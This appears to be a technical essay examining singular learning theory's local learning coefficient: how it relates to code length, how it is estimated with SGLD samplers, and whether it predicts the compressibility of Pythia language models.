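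The limit is stated in terms of draws from the prior, and a trained network is not such a draw. If a network has λ = 500 and the tolerance is one in a million, the leading term gives about 10^(−3,000) as the share of weight settings that predict equally well. Random draws would essentially never find one of these settings, but training does because it adjusts the weights to fit data. A rival code could favour the kinds of networks that training produces without violating the inequality, because those networks have little prior mass.

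If training produces no cell more than 2^c times as often as the prior does, the chance of a k-bit saving on a trained network is at most 2^(c−k). But if training always ends in a region with a prior mass of 2^(−5,000), then c is at least 5,000, and the bound allows any saving below 5,000 bits.

One remedy is to replace the prior with the distribution of trained networks, which depends on the data and the training algorithm. The inequality then holds for trained networks too, but it applies to a different code length from the one that λ describes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* studies description length under this distribution and bounds it with an incremental code. The sender and receiver share the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with a network trained on the earlier ones.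 Once the receiver has all the labels, she can rerun the training to obtain the final weights, so the sender doesn't need to transmit them.

The prequential regret is how much longer this message is than one that encodes all the labels with the final network. The paper proves that, when training fits the labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights. The expected regret can be computed from training runs alone, but it is only another upper limit on that description length.

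### Describing the network instead of the data

Even a tight limit on the length of the encoded data would not determine how short a description of the network can be. The theorem's message lets the receiver reconstruct the data. In the process, she obtains a network that predicts the data nearly as well as the sender's but may compute a different function.

For example, a network might have a single parameter, an angle φ, and predict probabilities of 1/2 + 0.1 cos φ on one input and 1/2 + 0.1 sin φ on another. If both true probabilities are 1/2, the summed squared error is 0.01 for every φ, so the volume of parameters within a given tolerance of the minimum loss does not shrink as the tolerance does. A message that only has to preserve the loss can leave out φ, but the predictions change with φ, so a message that describes them has to include it.

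Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss. For a trained network w* and another setting w, it is

L_B(w) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²,

where f_w(x) is the output of the network with parameters w. They note that KL divergence may suit language models better than squared distance. The behavioural loss is zero at w* and positive wherever the outputs differ on a training input. This also solves a practical problem, since developers often stop training before the network reaches a minimum of the training loss, and the local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum. In the example of the angle, the coefficient of the behavioural loss is 1/2.

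With the behavioural loss, the first part of the two-part code describes the network. If the parameter settings with L_B below ε have volume V_B(ε), a codeword of length log(volume of W / V_B(ε)) is enough to specify a network whose outputs on the training inputs are nearly the same as the trained network's. The leading term of this length is λ_B log(1/ε), where λ_B is the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss. The data no longer need to come from a distribution that the network can represent, because the loss compares outputs with those of the trained network. The outputs may still differ on other inputs, and the codeword's length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

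Bushnaq and colleagues argue that λ_B is at least as large as λ, the coefficient of the training loss, because matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss. This argument compares only the settings where each loss reaches its minimum, but the coefficient also depends on how steeply the loss rises around them. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.4 and the model again predicts 1/2 + w²/4. The best setting is w = 0, and the excess training loss near it is about 0.1w² nats, so λ = 1/2. The squared change in the prediction is w⁴/16, so λ_B = 1/4. The network's behaviour therefore takes fewer bits to preserve than its loss, because a small change in the prediction has a comparatively large effect on the loss when the loss is above the minimum that a prediction of 0.4 would reach.

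### Choosing a tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues also object to taking the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, where even the smallest difference between two functions counts. A trained network typically contains some noise along with the algorithm it has learned. They cite a transformer trained on modular addition that performs better after researchers remove parts of it. They would like to count two networks as the same if the networks match once such parts are removed.

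They therefore define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε),

which is the slope of log V against log ε. It tells us how many bits the codeword gains per halving of the tolerance, for tolerances near ε. Twice this slope, computed for the behavioural loss, is the network's effective parameter count, which they conjecture is also the number of parameters that an ideal representation of the network would need.

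Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the dependence on ε with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. This is the behavioural loss around w = 0 of a one-parameter network with two outputs, cw and w². The two terms are equal when w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. When ε is well above 2c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4), and the slope is 1/4. When ε is well below 2c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c, and the slope is 1/2. For the changeover they give c^(1/4), which for c = 0.1 would be 0.56 instead of the roughly 10⁻⁴ found here.

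Solving c²w² + w⁴ = ε for w² gives w² = (√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²)/2. The volume is twice the positive solution for w, and differentiating its logarithm gives

λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)).

The values for c = 0.1, with w between −1 and 1, are as follows.

| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count | Bits to name the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
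| 10⁻⁴ | 0.36 | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.46 | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 6.7 |

So this network has about half a parameter or about one, depending on how closely we want to reproduce it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose ε is an open problem. They suggest setting it to suit the question, for example near the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random seeds.

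To find the length of the codeword, we would have to add up the slopes over all coarser tolerances, because the slope at one tolerance does not determine it. At ε = 10⁻⁶, multiplying λ(ε) by log₂(1/ε) gives 9.9 bits, but the region takes only 6.7 bits to name. The product is too large because the slope is lower at coarser tolerances.

### What the code length leaves out

The message is short partly because the receiver already has the architecture, the permitted range of the weights and a program that turns weights into predictions. A designer could write the trained weights into the architecture as constants, and the message would then need no bits. The code length is therefore informative about a network only if the sender and receiver fix the architecture before training.

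The receiver also needs the list of distributions that the codewords refer to. With 1,000 parameters and 1,000 distinguishable values for each, the list has about 10^3,000 entries. No computer could store it, so the decoder would have to contain a rule for generating it. The rule could be short, but following it would take an impossible amount of computation, which the code length does not include. To compare the code length with the length of the shortest program for the network, we must first add the decoder's length to it.

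The leading term also omits the constant in the volume law, which can be as large as the leading term. For example, if the behavioural loss is c²(w₁² + … + w₁₀₀₀²), with each weight between −1 and 1, the coefficient is 500 for every positive c. At a tolerance of 0.01, the leading term is then 500 · log₂ 100, or about 3,320 bits.

We can check this against the exact volume. The acceptable settings form a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 0.1/c. With c = 1, the ball fills so little of the cube that specifying it takes about 7,260 bits, more than twice the leading term. The total is higher because the weights share one tolerance, so each must be more precise than if it alone used the whole tolerance. With c = 0.1, the ball is ten times wider and takes about 3,940 bits. Two networks can therefore have the same coefficient and tolerance while one takes about 3,320 more bits to describe.

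For sending data, the question is how many samples are needed for λ log n to approximate the redundancy well. Grünwald warns that even for regular models, the standard expansion of the code length is generally valid only when there are far fewer parameters than samples. In *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023) study linear models, including those with more parameters than samples. They define a description-length complexity that still works in that setting, and find that it depends on the structure of the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio as well as the number of parameters.

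The largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues compressed has 6.9 billion parameters. At 2,048 tokens per sample, one sample per parameter would take about 14 trillion tokens, and Grünwald's condition requires many times more. The requirement may be much milder for a singular model if 2λ can replace the parameter count, but the coding theorem does not establish how large n must be before the leading term outweighs the remainder.

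## Can the coefficient be measured in a real network?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is very hard to compute exactly, so researchers usually estimate it with a method that Lau and colleagues proposed. A program randomly perturbs the trained parameters, measures the average rise in loss, and multiplies it by a constant. The result is the estimated LLC.

### How the estimator works

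The program draws parameter settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the trained setting and L_n is the average loss on n samples. The first term favours settings with low loss, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly. The second term keeps the draws near w*, more tightly for larger γ. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*)).

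The volume law explains why this should return λ. For simplicity, we ignore the multiplicity and the localising term. V(ε) is then proportional to ε^λ, so the volume in a thin band around ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The draws weight each band by e^(−τε), where τ = nβ, so the average excess loss is λ/τ. Multiplying by τ gives λ. For example, the loss w⁴ has an average excess loss of 1/(4τ), which gives the correct λ of 1/4.

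Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because the average of nL_n then matches the leading terms of the free energy. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates Watanabe's theorem that the estimator's bias goes to zero as n grows. The theorem also states that if the model contains the true distribution, the estimator's variance is at most about λ/(2 log n) for large n. With λ = 500 and a million samples, the standard deviation is at most about 4, or less than 1% of λ.

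The theorem assumes exact draws from the distribution above. Traditional samplers compute the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which would take far too long for a large network. Lau and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which computes the gradient g on a small batch and adds noise. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = −(η/2) · (nβ · g + γ(w − w*)) + √η · ξ,

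where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh standard normal number for each parameter. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The program usually discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest.

### Counting directions at a finite temperature

Suppose the loss rises as ½μu² along some direction u, where μ is the curvature. Without the localising term, the draws have variance 1/(τμ) along u, so the average excess loss is 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives 1/2, whatever the curvature. So a loss with 1,000 curved directions gives an estimate of 500, and perfectly flat directions add nothing.

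The localising term changes this. By itself it would give the draws a standard deviation of r = 1/√γ in every direction. Together with the loss, it gives them a variance of 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and the estimate becomes

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

with one term for each direction. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use this formula to interpret estimates for language models. It is a soft count of the curved directions, with a cutoff at a curvature of 1/(τr²). A direction far above the cutoff adds almost 1/2, and one exactly at the cutoff adds 1/4. A direction far below it adds about ½τr²μ, which is close to zero. If every direction is far below the cutoff, the estimate is proportional to the total curvature, and doubling τ doubles it.

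The soft count also depends on the units we use to measure the weights, although λ does not. If we measure a weight in units ten times as large, the curvature in its direction becomes 100 times as large. With τr² = 0.1, raising a direction's curvature from 1 to 100 in this way increases its contribution to the estimate from 0.045 to 0.45, even though the network still computes the same function.

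### Tests on networks with known coefficients

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its parameters are highly degenerate. For instance, multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

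A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 weights. The formula gives λ = 50 if the product of its two weight matrices has full rank, 45.5 if the product has rank 4, and 37.5 if the product is zero. A regular model with 200 parameters would have λ = 100.

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 random deep linear networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The largest had up to 40 layers. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per network, kept the last tenth, and compared the estimate with the value given by Aoyagi's formula. A batch of 100 estimates took about 7 hours of GPU time for the largest class and 0.9 hours for the smallest.

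Five samplers were tested: plain SGLD; RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adjust each weight's step size to its recent gradients; and SGHMC and SGNHT, which give the parameters momentum. All five had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and combined low average error with less scatter. They also ranked pairs of networks by their coefficients more reliably. Their advantage was less clear for the smallest networks.

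Hitchcock and Hoogland rank RMSProp-SGLD first, partly because its failures are easy to see. If the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value λ can take. Adam-SGLD's estimates get worse gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true coefficient could miss the problem. RMSProp-SGLD was also more stable than plain SGLD on a four-layer transformer, for which no exact value is available.

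Some of the benchmark's reference values may be too low. Aoyagi's formula uses only the layer sizes and the rank of the product, so it gives the global coefficient, which can be lower than the local one. Suppose that in the ten-unit network the first matrix has rank 4 and the second is invertible. Near these weights, we can use the entries of the product as coordinates in place of the entries of the first matrix. The loss is then bowl-shaped in 100 coordinates, so the local coefficient is 50, but the formula gives 45.5. The benchmark can generate such weights because it decides separately for each layer whether to lower the rank.

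There is also no theoretical explanation for the samplers' success. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient can grow faster than that when M > 1. For example, if the loss is w⁴, an SGLD step without noise or localisation replaces w by w(1 − 2ητw²). Once w² exceeds 1/(ητ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and every later step is larger still. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why chains that start near a minimum still give good estimates.

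When a network's true coefficient is unknown, researchers can still check whether the estimate changes sensibly with the training settings. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to about zero. This supports using the estimate to compare similar networks, but an estimator wrong by a constant factor would have shown the same pattern.

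### Bounds from second derivatives

The Hessian limits λ without any sampling. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank k in a network with d parameters, then

k/2 ≤ λ ≤ k/2 + (d − k)/4.

*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024) presents both bounds. The lower bound was already in the literature, and Bushnaq proves the upper one.

The lower bound comes from the k directions with non-zero curvature, along which the loss rises quadratically. Near the minimum, higher-order terms are too small to cancel this rise, so settings with excess loss below ε must stay within a distance of order √ε in each of these directions. This limits their volume to order ε^(k/2).

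The quadratic term is zero in the other d − k directions. The cubic term must be zero too, since otherwise the loss would fall on one side of the minimum. The loss therefore rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance, and terms that mix the two kinds of direction don't change this conclusion. Every setting within order √ε in the curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the others has an excess loss of at most order ε. These settings fill a volume of order ε^(k/2 + (d−k)/4), so λ cannot exceed that exponent.

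The bounds are close together when most directions are curved. The ReLU network from the first section has 1,100 weights and 100 flat directions due to rescaling. If its Hessian has rank 1,000, the bounds place λ between 500 and 525. The flat directions also limit λ to at most 500, so it is exactly 500. For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, the bounds are 500 and 250,250.

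Finding the rank of a large Hessian also requires deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. Bushnaq suggests ignoring those too small to matter at a chosen noise scale. The rank then depends on a cutoff, as the soft count does.

### Estimates for language models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a preconditioned form of SGLD that adapts its step sizes as RMSProp does. Each estimate used four chains of 200 steps, or of 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

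The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic. They report that β = 1/log n did not give stable estimates, so they set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. With β = 1/log n, nβ would be about 30 when n is 150 and about 72,000 when n is a million.

With these settings, τr² is 30/300 = 0.1, so the soft count's cutoff is a curvature of 10. Directions with curvature well below 10 add almost nothing to the count.

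| Curvature μ | Contribution to the soft count at τr² = 0.1 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

These figures are for a quadratic loss and chains that run long enough to settle, and they leave out the effect of the preconditioning. Ji and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, the average over a shorter chain also depends on the step size and the number of steps.

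Within this approximation, the estimate can be small even when λ is huge. If a network had a billion parameters and a curvature of one millionth in every direction, λ would be 500 million, but the soft count would be only 50. An estimate of 300 could come from about 600 very steep directions, or from any number of shallow ones whose curvatures add up to 6,000.

The tests on deep linear networks used an nβ of about 72,000 and a γ of 1, which put the cutoff at about 0.000014, roughly 700,000 times lower than for Pythia. This comparison is rough because curvatures in the two kinds of network may differ in size. Still, accurate estimates at the lower cutoff are little evidence that estimates at the higher one are accurate.

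In theory, the temperature should not change the estimates, because the factor nβ in front of the average cancels its effect. Urdshals and colleagues find that it does change them in practice. They therefore use the same settings throughout a model's training and compare its checkpoints with each other, assuming that the temperature doesn't distort the comparison.

The soft count shows how that assumption could fail. Suppose one network has 100 directions with curvature 100, another has 10,000 directions with curvature 0.01, and all their other directions are flat. The first has λ = 50 and the second λ = 5,000. Their soft counts are 45 and 5 at τr² = 0.1, which reverses the ranking, and 50 and 455 at τr² = 10, which ranks them correctly. Smaller changes in the settings may not affect the ranking much. When Ji and colleagues doubled or halved the temperature or the radius r for 18 components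 of a Pythia model, the ranking hardly changed.

### How far the samples move

The estimator is meant to explore the neighbourhood of the trained network. Ji and colleagues tested whether SGLD stays in that neighbourhood in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The model's task was to predict closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. They tried the standard settings of a widely used software package (γ = 100 and nβ = 636) on the full model and on five individual components at four stages of training.

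After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by about three times their root-mean-square size with a step size of 10⁻⁵, and about seven times with 10⁻⁴. None of the 48 chains ended with the model's predictions nearly unchanged. At the smaller step size, most of the estimates were negative, although λ cannot be negative. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the gradient steps, which in effect trained the model further on the bracket task and pushed its loss below the starting value.

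In another experiment, with much weaker localisation, the average loss of the full model rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models kept almost none of the improvement from training.

Stronger localisation can leave the loss with almost no influence on where the sampler goes. Ji and colleagues calculate that the localisation strength γ would have to be about 700,000 to keep the weights within about 5% of their typical size. At that value, the draws are random perturbations of the trained weights.

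They did not test nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and they used plain SGLD without preconditioning. Their results therefore do not directly show how far the published Pythia chains moved. With γ = 300, the localising term lets each weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.058. Judging by the displacements Ji and colleagues report, this is roughly two to four times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B, although chains of 100 or 200 steps may not spread that far.

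### A count that keeps growing

Ji and colleagues also measured the curvatures directly. They varied the weights of one attention head or MLP (a layer's feed-forward block) at a time and used the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions as the loss. Like the behavioural loss in the previous section, this loss has an exact minimum at the trained weights. Random perturbations of 2.5% of the typical weight size nearly always preserved the predictions, and the loss matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04% in the median case.

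At this scale the soft count should be accurate, and it requires only the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, which is the Hessian of this loss. Ji and colleagues estimated the sum over eigenvalues by multiplying the matrix by random vectors, without storing the matrix. They did this for all 144 components at 154 stages of training.

The table applies their median results for the final model to an attention head with about 2.1 million parameters and a total curvature of 0.1, a typical value in that model.

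| τr² | Cutoff curvature | Soft count as a share of ½τr² × total curvature | Soft count for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 10⁻² | 0.87 | 4 |
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 0.58 | 29 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.28 | 140 |
| 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 540 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 2,150 |

Ji and colleagues measure each weight relative to the typical size in its matrix, so these values of τr² cannot be compared with the 0.1 calculated for the published Pythia settings. The results also come from one model and one artificial task.

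At small τr², the estimate mainly reflects total curvature. Ji and colleagues sampled all 144 components at τr² = 10 with a method that does not rely on SGLD, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with total curvature.

If a component had some steep directions and the rest were flat, the count would level off once the cutoff fell below the steep group. For example, with 1,000 directions of curvature 1, the count would be 495 at τr² = 100 and stay near 500 at higher values. We could then call 500 the coefficient, and the exact settings would matter little. In Pythia-1B, however, the count grows roughly as (τr²)^0.6 between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster from there to 10⁸. There is no gap between steep and flat directions, and the smallest curvatures the method detected are around 10⁻⁹.

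A limiting λ can still exist, but it may only appear once the cutoff is below all these tiny curvatures. For an attention head, λ could be anywhere up to about a million, which is half the parameter count. The soft count of 140 in the table describes the head at one particular cutoff, so it is not a rough measurement of λ. It is closer to the coefficient at a chosen tolerance, λ(ε), from the previous section.

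We can also express the growth in terms of the tolerance, measured as the average excess loss of the draws, which is the soft count divided by τ. If the count grows as τ^0.6 at a fixed radius, the excess loss falls as τ^(−0.4), so the count grows as the excess loss to the power −1.5. For the head in the table, with r = 0.1, this holds for excess losses from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ down to 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Halving the tolerance in this range multiplies the coefficient by about 2.8. With a single λ, every halving would add the same number of bits to the code length, but here each halving adds nearly three times as many as the one before.

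## Do networks with a larger estimated coefficient compress less?

Even if estimated LLCs are far from the true values, they might show which of two networks is harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. For checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, they estimated the LLC and compressed the weights by several methods. They then found how much compression raised the loss by 0.5 nats per token. With most methods, checkpoints with larger estimates could be compressed less before the loss rose by that amount.

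A rise of 0.5 nats in loss is large, cutting the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 61% of its earlier value. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss curves for quantization rise slowly with compression up to that point and steeply beyond it. Other tolerances gave similar results. The researchers left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable.

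### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a grid. The grid here runs from −c to c, and any weight outside that range moves to the nearest end. With n_q levels, the spacing is c/(n_q/2 − 1). For example, eight levels give a spacing of c/3 and seven possible values, which Urdshals and colleagues count as log₂ 8 = 3 bits per weight. A small c shrinks the largest weights and a large c makes the grid coarse, so they search for the c that gives the lowest loss after rounding. The critical level n_q* is the smallest n_q that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5 nats.

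Within each model, n_q* rises with the estimated LLC, and the relationship is close to linear for a long stretch of training. The linear fits account for at least 98% of the variation in n_q* (R² ≥ 0.98) across the checkpoints they include. They leave out some checkpoints, shown as transparent points in the plots, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. The checkpoint at step 90,000 is also missing for the 14M and 70M models because the quantization algorithm failed on it.

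In a cruder version, c is the absolute value of the largest weight, so a single extreme weight can make the whole grid coarse. The critical level still rises with the estimate, but straight lines fit the relationship less well. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that choosing c to minimise the loss may probe the neighbourhood of the trained weights better.

### Factorization, noise and pruning

Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices by dropping its smallest singular values. For instance, keeping 100 of the 1,000 singular values of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix reduces a million numbers to 200,100. Urdshals and colleagues factorized the matrices in selected layers. They avoided factorizing consecutive layers, the first and last layers, and the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back. They measured compressibility by the fraction of the model's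 parameters left when the loss had risen by 0.5 nats.

This fraction mostly grows with the estimated LLC, as expected if complex networks compress less. In Pythia-6.9B, however, it levels off late in training while the estimate keeps rising. The loss curves of these late checkpoints bend at 1 to 1.5 nats, so a tolerance of 0.5 may not mark a comparable point for them. The smallest models are also not very informative, because their embeddings hold most of the parameters and the fraction stays close to 1 whatever happens to the other matrices.

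Urdshals and colleagues also added random noise to the weights and looked for the noise level σ that raised the loss by 0.5 nats. When the noise was proportional to each weight's size, this level was mostly lower for checkpoints with larger estimated coefficients. The relation was less clear when every weight received noise of the same size. They think changes in the size of the weights during training probably affected this result.

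For pruning, they set the weight matrices of randomly chosen attention heads to zero, retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recorded the lowest training loss reached. They did not compare critical values with the estimated LLC because the resulting curves were so uneven. The pruning experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether networks with a larger estimated coefficient compress less. Pruning is also a less direct test than rounding, since retraining can move the network away from the neighbourhood where they estimated the coefficient.

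Urdshals and colleagues also excluded the step 90,000 checkpoint of Pythia-14M from the cruder quantization, factorization and noise results. Its estimated LLC was very large, which they attribute to unstable training.

### The predicted number of bits

To explain why quantization should depend on λ, Urdshals and colleagues give an argument that is less formal than their coding theorem. Suppose each of d weights ranges over an interval of length 1, and the grid has spacing h. Each weight then has about 1/h levels, and each grid cell has volume h^d. If the cell around the trained setting lies entirely inside the region with excess loss below ε, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. They replace this requirement with a condition on volume, that the cell must be no larger than the region. Leaving out the multiplicity and the constant in the volume law, the coarsest allowed grid satisfies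 h^d = ε^λ. Taking logarithms gives the number of bits per weight,

b* = log₂ n_q* = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell must have a smaller volume than the low-loss region to fit inside it, but a smaller volume doesn't guarantee that it fits. For example, the loss w₁² doesn't depend on w₂. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.0001, the low-loss region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with area 0.04. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip. If the cell is centred on the strip, the loss reaches 0.01 at its edges, a hundred times the tolerance.

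A square cell that fits must have sides of at most 0.02. That takes 100 levels per weight, or 6.6 bits, which is ½ log₂(1/ε). With λ/d = 1/4, the formula gives only 3.3 bits per weight. Using 6.6 bits for w₁ and none for w₂ would achieve that average, but a uniform grid must use the same precision for both.

The gap between the formula's bit count and a uniform grid's widens as the share of flat directions grows. If k of d directions are curved and the rest are flat, then λ = k/2, and the formula gives (k/2d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. A uniform grid still needs about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight plus a constant, because the curved directions set the spacing for every weight. A network's flat directions usually involve many weights at once, so even a grid with a different precision for each weight could not make full use of them.

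For a network with a billion weights and λ = 500, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5 nats, or 500 bits for the whole network. The smallest usable version of the grid that Urdshals and colleagues use has four levels, which count as two bits per weight, far more than the formula gives. This version allows each weight to be −c, 0 or c.

Underestimating λ cannot be the whole explanation. Even with λ at its maximum of d/2, the formula gives only half a bit per weight at this tolerance. The result is so low partly because the formula omits a constant, which more than doubled the code length in the earlier example of a 1,000-dimensional ball. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is also far from the limit of small ε, where the volume law applies.

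The paper reports its critical levels only in plots, but a separate study of the same models gives numbers. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded the weights of six Pythia models to two, three and four bits, using 20 checkpoints per model up to step 98,000. Their method, GPTQ, is more elaborate than simple rounding. They fitted the rise in loss as

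0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings and P the number of bits per weight. Setting the rise to 0.5 nats gives the critical P. For a billion parameters, it is about 1.9 bits at step 2,000 and 2.8 bits at step 90,000, millions of times more than the formula's result for λ = 500.

We can also use this fit to check how the number of bits changes with tolerance and model size. Halving the tolerance raises a requirement of 3 bits to 3.4, which is close to the half-bit increase expected for a uniform grid, whereas the formula adds only λ/d bits. For a model forty times larger with the same training data, the requirement falls by 14%. The formula would reduce it by a factor of forty if the two models had similar coefficients, as the estimates in the hundreds at every size might suggest.

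### Levels or bits

The formula predicts that the number of bits, log₂ n_q*, increases linearly with λ, so the number of levels, n_q*, should grow exponentially, as (1/ε)^(λ/d). The paper's introduction describes the observed relation as linear in bits, but the plots show a linear increase in levels. Urdshals and colleagues incorrectly say that the formula leads us to expect this linear increase in levels.

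This exponential is almost straight when λ/d is tiny, but only because n_q* barely rises above 1. It cannot explain a straight line among grids with four or more levels, where equal steps in levels add unequal numbers of bits. Going from 8 to 16 levels adds one bit, while going from 16 to 24 adds 0.6.

A high R² doesn't show whether the number of levels or the number of bits follows a straight line. Suppose the number of levels rises exactly linearly and doubles over the range of a fit. A straight line fitted to the number of bits would still have an R² of 0.99, or 0.97 if the levels quadrupled. The slope would be a better test, because under the formula it is inversely proportional to the number of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues fit a separate line to each model, so R² could be high even if the slopes didn't follow this rule.

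### Two measures of damage

The correlation may have a simpler explanation. Sampling and rounding both perturb the weights, and a checkpoint that is sensitive to one may well be sensitive to the other. The published LLC estimates describe how the network responds to much more damaging changes than the compression tests allow. With nβ at 30, as it was for the Pythia models, an estimate of 300 means that the sampled networks had on average 10 nats more loss than the trained one. An average rise of 0.5 nats, the tolerance used for compression, would give an estimate of only 15.

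Rounding to a grid with spacing h gives each weight an error spread evenly between −h/2 and h/2, with variance h²/12. If the loss is quadratic and the errors are independent, the expected rise in loss is h²T/24, where T is the total curvature. For a fixed range c, the critical number of levels is then proportional to √T.

If most curvatures are well below the estimator's cutoff, the estimated LLC is roughly proportional to T, and n_q* would rise as the square root of the estimate, whatever the true λ. Over a doubling of the estimate, a square-root curve is nearly straight, and a linear fit to it has an R² of 0.998.

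Curvature and quantization error also changed together in a transformer with 160 million parameters that Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained for *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. Total curvature stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, and quantization error behaved in much the same way.

But the noise experiments do not fit this explanation well. For a quadratic loss, adding noise of size σ to every weight raises the loss by σ²T/2 on average. If the estimate simply measured T, its relation to equal-sized noise should have been especially clear, but it was less clear than the relation to proportional noise. The sampler's adaptive step sizes may be partly responsible, since short chains can move some weights much further than others. Loss increases of several nats are also too large for a quadratic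 approximation to be reliable. Urdshals and colleagues do not test whether the estimated LLC predicts compressibility better than total curvature does.

### The effect of training time

Both the estimated LLC and the critical level rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical level against the training step gives curves much like those against the estimated LLC, and say this is expected because the estimate increases with the step. For the same reason, any other quantity that rises steadily during training could produce a similar plot.

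Two curves can have an R² of 0.98 merely because both rise during training. For example, the logarithm and square root of the step number have an R² of about 0.98 when sampled every thousand steps from 10,000 to 90,000. Starting from step 2,000 instead lowers it to about 0.95, so leaving out early checkpoints can improve such a fit. Training time can also help predict quantization loss without any measure of the loss landscape. The law fitted by Ouyang and colleagues describes this loss in the same family of models using only the number of training tokens, model size and bit width. The nine models also share their data and its order, so they are not nine independent checks.

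The three smallest models could help separate the two explanations because their estimated LLCs, unlike those of the larger models, do not rise smoothly. If the critical level rose and fell at the same checkpoints as the estimate, a shared upward trend could not explain the match. The paper does not report this comparison.

Later checkpoints may be harder to compress because of the falling learning rate rather than the additional training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that in SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, quantization error stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall. They also trained their 160-million-parameter transformer on amounts of data ranging from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the final quantization errors were similar.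 In Pythia, the learning rate falls gradually for almost all of training, so later checkpoints have been trained both on more data and at a lower rate.

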